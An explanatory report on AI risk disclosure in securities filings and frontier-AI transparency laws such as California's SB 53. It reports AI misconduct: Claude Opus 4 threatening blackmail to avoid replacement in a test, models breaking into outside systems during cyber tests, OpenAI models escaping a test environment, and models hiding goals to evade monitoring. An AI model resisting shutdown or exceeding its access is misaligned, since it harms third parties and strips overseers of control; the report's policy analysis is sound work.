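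Checking the text against outside facts has the best support, although the evidence is indirect. Companies in industries with frequent lawsuits softened their language less, probably because a court may later compare their words with what happened. Rewording also can't change the facts. No matter how the invented company describes its Dayton plant, its headcount has fallen by 200, and the cost of closing the plant should appear in its audited accounts.

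The Facebook and Alphabet cases showed that public records don't contain every fact that matters. A reviewer who suspects that such a fact is missing has to ask the company, and an investigator may have to demand its internal records.

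## Studies of what companies say about AI in securities filings

Using a word-list search, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 13 percent of 10-Ks for 2020 mentioned AI, compared with 51 percent for 2024. The share of companies mentioning it in their risk factors grew faster, from 4 percent to 43 percent. Companies may have begun to examine a new risk, or their lawyers may have just added another item to a long list of risks. Counting mentions can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have also tried to judge how much information the new text contains.

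### A close reading of fifty 10-Ks

By 2024, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their description of the business, while only 7 percent mentioned it in the description but not in the risk factors. The mentions found only in risk factors may still describe real risks, because a company that doesn't use AI can lose customers to a rival that does or suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack.

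Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 filings. Ten came from the largest US technology companies and 20 from companies picked at random. The other 20 came from companies that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but didn't mention it in their business description. Two researchers independently sorted 444 sentences into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks, then discussed their disagreements. "Societal" covered harms such as discrimination, fraud and unreliable systems.

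They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For 95.5 percent of sentences, the two researchers agreed on whether a reputational risk was present, but kappa was only 0.75. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 82 percent, which is high because few sentences concerned reputation and "no" was usually the right answer. Agreement on legal risks was lower, at 90 percent, but kappa was higher, at 0.80. Kappa was lowest for competitive risk, at 0.60.

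These scores are respectable, but they show only that the two readers agreed on what each sentence was about. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also report that boilerplate was common in all three groups, and that the big technology companies tended to blame societal risks on misuse by other people. They acknowledge that they had no systematic way to measure boilerplate, so their finding about it is an impression from careful reading and can't be used to tell whether the 2025 filings were any better.

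Their findings about which topics the filings omit are easier to check. They found no sentence about dangerous AI capabilities, jobs lost to AI or AI's environmental effects, even though the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop advanced models. The word list may have missed a few sentences that referred to AI only as "these systems", but probably not a whole discussion.

### What companies report between annual filings

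A 10-K can be months behind events, so Strauss and colleagues looked at 8-Ks. They collected 7,856 that concerned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They grouped the filings by the item number each company reported under and used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to label the tone as positive, negative or neutral.

Almost all the filings concerned business matters, such as contracts for computing power, licences to use AI models, or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Of the 7,440 filings with enough usable text, the model labelled two-thirds as positive and 18 percent as negative.

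Strauss and colleagues did not measure substance, and tone is a poor substitute for it. For example, an 8-K announcing a three-year, $200 million cloud contract is both positive and specific. They also don't report comparing the model's labels with a person's. The 1,367 negative filings could describe AI failures, or they could announce poor quarterly results and only mention AI in passing.

The pattern is partly due to the design of the 8-K, which has items for major contracts and, since 2023, serious cyberattacks, but none for a failure of an AI system. A company that wanted to report such a failure would probably use Item 8.01, a voluntary category for anything else investors might want to know. Strauss and colleagues found that companies used this item heavily for AI news, and concluded that many were unsure where to report it.

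A company's size also affects what it has to report. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together filed only 56 of the 7,856 documents, or 0.7 percent. An AI error that cost $20 million could ruin a small lender, which would have to tell its investors. The same loss might not be material to Amazon, so the largest AI companies can have the most incidents and still have the fewest to report.

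### Language models and British annual reports

The AI Risk Observatory, by Jaworski and Sutton, is the only one of these three studies that rated substance systematically. It covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. A program first extracted 24,189 passages containing a term from a fixed list, along with two paragraphs on either side. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each passage by whether it described the company's own use of AI, a risk, a supplier or actual harm.

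The model also rated each risk passage on the three-level scale described earlier, from boilerplate to substantive. Passages at the middle level, moderate, name a specific area of risk but don't explain how the problem would arise or what the company is doing about it. An example is "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations".

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports rated substantive on AI risk |
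|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The British figure of 41 percent is close to the American figure of 43 percent, and both cover roughly the same period, because reports published in 2025 mostly describe 2024. Companies in the two countries follow different rules, and the researchers used different methods, so the growth in mentions is probably not a quirk of one study.

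Only about 11 percent of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk were rated boilerplate, and about 10 percent were rated substantive. The rest were rated moderate, so most companies had identified a particular risk without going into further detail. The substantive share has stayed at roughly a tenth since 2023, while the number of companies mentioning AI risk has grown sharply.

Jaworski and Sutton describe the 4.3 percent figure as the share of reports that contain substantive disclosure, but they gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, with ties going to the higher rating. A report with two moderate passages and one excellent one counts as moderate, so the share of reports with at least one substantive passage is probably higher.

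To test the model, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports, then reviewed every disagreement with the model and decided which answer was right. By that standard, the model found 97 percent of the risk passages, and 82 percent of its risk labels were correct. It did worse on passages about companies' own use of AI, where only 57 percent of its labels were correct. At these rates, the model would report about 18 percent more risk passages than exist, and about 70 percent more passages on use.

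Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the person saw its answers before settling on the final labels. The test reports also came from only 15 large companies, and the 97 percent figure excludes anything the word list missed. More importantly, the test measured whether the model recognized what a passage was about. Jaworski and Sutton give no comparable figures for the three-level rating, so their most striking result is the least tested. They call the rating an approximate indicator and the line between moderate and substantive "inherently subjective".

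The companies reported almost no actual harm. The model tagged nine passages in seven reports as harm, and Jaworski and Sutton read them and found that only five described real incidents. In the test sample, the model had wrongly tagged 40 of 474 passages as harm, which is hard to reconcile with only nine tags in the whole collection unless the researchers changed the system in between. They don't take the low count as evidence that AI rarely causes harm, and suggest looking for incidents in court filings, enforcement records and incident databases.

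They offer several explanations for the vagueness. Annual reports may encourage cautious language, or companies may not yet have worked out how to manage the risk. Companies may also mention AI mainly to show regulators that they have thought about it, or avoid details that could be used against them in court. These explanations call for different remedies, but a reader can't tell from the text which of them apply. If companies have nothing specific to report yet, for example, demanding specifics will mostly lead them to make some up.

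### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, which also competes in AI, had 38 pages of them in a filing of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. If SpaceX's pages held as many words as Anthropic's, its risk factors would run to about 28,500 words.

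The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence that the company was being frank. Risk sections have grown across the market since 2012, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote one of 50,400 words, though its products pose no plausible threat to civilization. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

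The content is much less common. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it operate with great autonomy. It warns that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It acknowledges that its models may improve faster than its ability to safeguard them.

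Some of the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 concern its own operations. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. A model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their goals, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions. Nolan also reports a warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

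Anthropic also disclosed incidents that had already happened. According to Mills, four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

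### The same risk in a safety document

According to Mills's summary of the S-1, Anthropic warns that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. Readers can compare this warning with an account in one of Anthropic's own safety documents.

Anthropic had described such behaviour in much more detail in May 2025, in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable.

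The system card also explains that the testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other choices, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The prospectus wording, as Mills summarizes it, is vaguer and gentler than the system card's. It attributes the behaviour to models across the industry and describes it as resembling blackmail, while the system card calls it blackmail. An investor who read only the summary wouldn't know which model did this, how often, or in what circumstances. The 84 percent figure makes the behaviour more alarming, but the contrived scenario makes it less so.

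The S-1 is naturally less detailed than the system card, which spends more than a hundred pages on two models, because the S-1 has to cover a whole business, including its debts and its dependence on a few large customers. But its risk factors run to 93 pages, so there was room for another paragraph.

### Candour or legal protection

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning". The best evidence for this view is the account of the break-ins. Anthropic said they had already happened, which Facebook failed to do about the misuse of its users' data, and gave enough detail for someone to investigate.

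Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had nearly the opposite impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He dismisses much of the rest of the filing as repetitive boilerplate.

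His complaint about wording fits the press accounts. Ortutay describes the key passage as a discussion of "concerns" that advanced AI could threaten humanity, which is weaker than Anthropic stating that it could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more precise in public. Nolan reports that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, but the warning that she and Ortutay quote includes no figure.

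The warnings, as risk factors, also don't commit Anthropic to any action, such as running a test, delaying a model or stopping its training. If something did go wrong, Anthropic's lawyers could point to the warning in court. Unlike a mining company's warning that its tunnels may collapse, Anthropic's may even help sell the shares, because a technology that could threaten humanity must also be very powerful. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

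Hardly any other company warns of human extinction, so this passage would not count as boilerplate, but the phrases quoted above would score zero for specificity. If other AI companies copy Anthropic's wording when they go public, the same sentences could become boilerplate within a few years.

Anthropic is candid in parts of the filing, but the most dramatic passages are not the most candid. The company had warned about catastrophe for years before it had shares to sell, and it risked little by repeating the warning. Telling investors that its models had broken into other people's computers was riskier.

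### The SEC's cases over false AI claims

The SEC has so far acted mainly against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, a practice called "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

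The case most relevant to corporate filings is against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through restaurant orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had at first presented another company's technology as its own, and had later claimed that its product eliminated human order-taking, although most orders still needed human help. Presto settled, and the SEC imposed no penalty, partly because of the company's poor finances.

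Private investors have also sued companies over their AI claims. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of 7 such securities class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. They call the growth "near exponential", but three numbers, one of them for an incomplete year, are weak evidence for that.

An investigator can prove this kind of falsehood fairly easily from the company's own records, which will show whether people were taking the orders. Understating a danger is much harder to prove, because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. None of these four SEC cases was about a company telling investors too little about the harm its AI could do.

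### A proposal for more disclosure

SEC staff have asked for better disclosures about AI without a new rule. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the staff told companies in 2024 to define what they meant by AI, describe risks specific to their own business, and have evidence for their claims.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee went further in December 2025, recommending guidance under which companies would define AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report separately on its material effects on their internal operations and their customers. Atkins objected that existing rules already require companies to disclose the material effects of any technology, and he warned against writing a new requirement for every new development.

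Atkins is right about the law, since materiality doesn't depend on the cause of a loss. But companies wrote the 2024 filings under the same rules, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found much of the text generic. It is unclear whether special guidance on AI would help. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved. A shared definition of AI would at least make companies' disclosures easier to compare.

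EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) points out that neither the staff guidance nor the committee's proposal is a Commission rule. So a company can't break them, though it can still break the general ban on misleading investors.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, has said he is using that ban. Four days after Anthropic's filing became public, he told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) linked this examination to investors' fears that circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another's purchases, are inflating a bubble. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock also said his lawyers are looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of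 AI, and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media.

More cases may follow. WilmerHale reports that SEC leaders regard the past year's low enforcement numbers as a starting point and are encouraging staff to open cases that fit their priorities. Woodcock says those priorities concern people who lose money through deception, so a company that accurately tells investors about a dangerous product is unlikely to face a case under them.

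### Harm to people who don't own shares

In securities law, whether information is material depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. The company could argue that such a small expected loss is immaterial.

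Anthropic disclosed catastrophic risks anyway, but it described them as threats to its business. Ortutay quotes a warning that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic. Injuries to people are relevant to this disclosure only because of how others might react to them.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to others. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned excessive reliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of workers' skills. The proposed statement would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority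 to overrule it.

Some of Chakravorti's examples are unfair to Anthropic. One is a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, and another is the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing material for OpenAI. Neither involved Anthropic's products. He also created the register he uses as the standard. His point about skills is stronger, because it applies to a company that sells software to do people's work, and because customers who can no longer check that work may eventually become a problem for shareholders too.

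Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law already requires it to report at least every two years on how it has served that purpose and those interests. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe effort rather than results. The law gives the company little reason to do more, because it owes the report to its stockholders, and only they can sue to make the directors do this balancing.

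## What frontier AI developers must publish, and how it differs from a corporate filing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, covers harm to the public that securities law mostly leaves out. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a fall in share value doesn't count as damage to property.

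### What California requires

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Most duties apply only to large developers.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of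 people bad medical advice, one at a time, would not meet this definition.

Developers have to produce four kinds of document:

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Developer's website |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer's website |
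| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |

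The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The law doesn't set the thresholds, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 don't commit the company to anything, whereas California can penalize a large developer for breaking a promise in its framework, which also gives developers a reason to promise little.

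A smaller developer's transparency report can be very short, because it needs only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish. The report isn't due until release, so a model may go through months of testing and internal use before the public reads anything about it.

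The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might therefore not have to report it.

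In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that a month later OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. The head of an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might be necessary but would raise costs for OpenAI's smaller rivals.

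Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymized and combined information. Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A reader of a redacted framework at least knows that something is missing, unlike a reader of a 10-K that leaves out a risk.

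SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty clause names only large developers and sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. By comparison, Alphabet settled the investors' suit over its Google+ disclosures for $350 million.

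### New York, Illinois and the European Union

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Developers in both states must publish frameworks and report incidents to officials (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

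New York is stricter in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and has created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The safety reports are confidential, but in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

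Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that an independent third party audit large developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and Dunne (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction has such a requirement.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law because its default threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth as high. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send their frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public generally sees only summaries. Developers' deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.

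A developer can publish one document under several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. This can confuse readers. For example, one of the document's four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

Federal legislation could change the form of these documents. All three state laws let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. More state laws of this kind wouldn't necessarily produce many more documents, since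 they would mostly cover the same companies.

### How much there is to read

Senator Scott Wiener, the law's main sponsor, described its targets as "a small number of well-resourced companies" in his 2025 statement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Between five and ten large developers probably meet the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

Model releases account for most of the public documents. OpenAI released three major models between June and September 2026, each with a system card. If ten large developers each released eight models a year, a generous estimate, they would publish 80 transparency reports and maintain ten frameworks, compared with about 7,000 new 10-Ks. At the SEC's rate of roughly eleven annual report reviews per employee, eight people could read all the developers' documents.

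The documents vary in length. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is about 20 pages long. In spring 2025, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model was 120 pages, while Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so developers can still write a great deal or very little.

Developers also revise their frameworks often. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in just over two years. Google DeepMind had published three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, and OpenAI had published two versions of its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept the older document in use. Some revisions were minor and others changed the thresholds, so the number of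 versions doesn't show how much a company's commitments changed.

No central database like EDGAR collects these documents. Each developer publishes them on its own website, under its own titles and headings. To compare versions, a reader needs to find the earlier one or have saved a copy.

### The comparison with 10-Ks

| | 10-Ks | Frontier developers' public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparable documents | About 7,000 a year, with electronic filings back to 1993 | Probably fewer than 100 a year; legally required only since 2026 |
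| Fixed form | Numbered sections and tagged figures | Required subjects, but no standard headings, order or tags |
| Independent audit | Annual audit of the financial statements | None required in California or New York; annual audit of safety practices in Illinois |
| Liability | SEC cases, investors' lawsuits and, in serious cases, criminal charges | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and only the Attorney General can sue for it |
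| Known bad cases to learn from | Hundreds of enforcement cases and corrected accounts | A few public allegations |
| Stability of what is measured | Accounting rules change, but revenue and debt stay broadly comparable | Developers set their own thresholds and can rewrite them |

Two of these differences need qualification. A developer with shareholders can also face securities liability if it misleads them about safety, so its largest legal risk may exceed the $1 million limit. Many known accounting cases took years to come to light, so the absence of proven violations under a law less than a year old is weak evidence that developers are complying.

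AI audits also differ from financial audits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, investigating and verifying companies' safety protocols. But accounting firms check every company against the same detailed rules. If an AI auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

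The last row of the table may be the hardest to change. OpenAI says in its framework that its tests before release measure "proxies" for dangerous capabilities, and that its final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because better tools or instructions may bring out more. This is sensible, but it means two models with the same published score may not be equally dangerous. OpenAI also expects to keep updating the framework as models, tests and legal requirements change.

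### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has checked these documents as an outsider by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards. In September 2026 it used that comparison to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to Forlini and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

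The framework divides severe risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For all but manipulation, it describes three tiers of capability. At tier 2 for loss of control, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

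The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none, and the cards had no sections that matched the four categories.

OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

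This answers part of the complaint. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk under the Preparedness Framework, and it describes tier 3 for cyberattacks in similar terms, so a reader could guess the missing tier. But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control, so a reader has no basis for guessing that tier. Loss of control was the most important category missing from Astra's card, which OpenAI published less than two months after disclosing the escape.

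OpenAI has some room to argue, because it says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But SB 53 requires developers to summarize the assessments they made under their frameworks and the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out, it appears to have broken that rule. If it assigned none, it has to explain how it reviewed the tiers for each category before release. The Midas Project therefore seems to have the stronger case, but only OpenAI's internal records could show whether it assigned tiers.

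OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute. In February, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The safety report published with the model had given the same interpretation, so a reader who checked the model against the framework alone would have reached a different conclusion from one who read both documents.

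California has pursued OpenAI, but mainly over the break-ins. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). His office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued in mid-November and accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

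The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state can use a violation of another law to prove unfair competition, so it may still rely on SB 53. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, gave false assurances about its test environments, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The introduction doesn't mention the missing tiers.

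### Detail and verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 support that prediction. A nonprofit noticed the missing tiers, and the state alleges that OpenAI learned of its models' attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

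Under SB 53, developers can't retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They may know about problems that never appear in a framework or system card.

A November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends the law's basic approach. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

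Singer and colleagues say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. For verification, they recommend that the state develop organizations and methods for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They have varied experience with the subject, though some now have a stake in it. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.

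More detail would have helped in the dispute over tiers. California could require each transparency report to list every risk category in the developer's framework and give the tier for each, or a reason for not assigning one. Clearer thresholds would also help. After the Hugging Face attack, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they couldn't tell whether the models had crossed OpenAI's own "critical" threshold. One suggested that to cross it, a model might have to demonstrate a more severe attack, such as taking control of the core of an operating system.

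A more detailed framework wouldn't have revealed how often OpenAI's safeguards failed. According to the state's complaint, the company admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

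## Which techniques carry over to AI developers' documents

People who review AI developers' documents have much less to read than SEC staff, which is a great advantage. But several techniques that researchers use on company filings won't work on so few documents, because those techniques find patterns across thousands of companies.

### Sixty documents a year

If ten developers each published six documents a year, counting transparency reports and revised frameworks, a reviewer would have 60 texts, compared with about 7,000 new 10-Ks. If 5 percent of the 60 contained a material falsehood, that would be three cases a year. Nobody knows the true share, but the argument changes little if it is 2 percent (about one case) or 10 percent (six).

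Researchers could train fraud classifiers on 10-Ks because decades of SEC enforcement had given them hundreds of known cases. If AI developers' documents included three such cases a year, collecting 300 would take a century, even if someone caught every one. If all three cases in a given year came from the same developer, a classifier would learn that developer's vocabulary, much as the accounting detector learned to recognize Delphi.

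Testing a classifier would be as hard as training it. If it caught two of three false documents in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from 9 to 99 percent. After ten years, with 20 caught out of 30, the interval would still run from 47 to 83 percent, and by then the documents would probably be very different from the early ones.

Trained fraud classifiers don't carry over to AI developers' documents. Even a working classifier wouldn't help much, because a handful of people could read all 60 documents, and a ranking would only tell them which to open first.

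Outlier detection has the advantage of needing no known cases, but ten AI developers are too few to show what is normal. The SEC's system for investment advisers could compare each firm with thousands of others. If a program measures 20 unrelated features of each developer's documents, such as length and tone, the average developer will be highest or lowest on four of them by chance alone.

A simple grid would work better, with a row for each developer and a column for each subject the law requires. An empty cell is informative even if the grid covers only ten developers. The Midas Project, for example, noticed without using statistics that OpenAI's system cards gave no tier for loss of control.

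Statistical outlier detection could still help an auditor who has access to a developer's internal test logs, which may record thousands of runs. The auditor could look for results that bunch just below a threshold, much as researchers looked for missing fours in earnings per share.

### Tracking single commitments

Comparing versions carries over best. It worked on 10-Ks because companies edit last year's text instead of starting again, and because investors could average a weak signal over thousands of stocks. The signal was weak because an edit to a 10-K is at most a hint of trouble elsewhere in the company. AI developers also edit their frameworks, but a reviewer doesn't need to average across them, because a single edit can change what the developer has promised and what California can hold it to.

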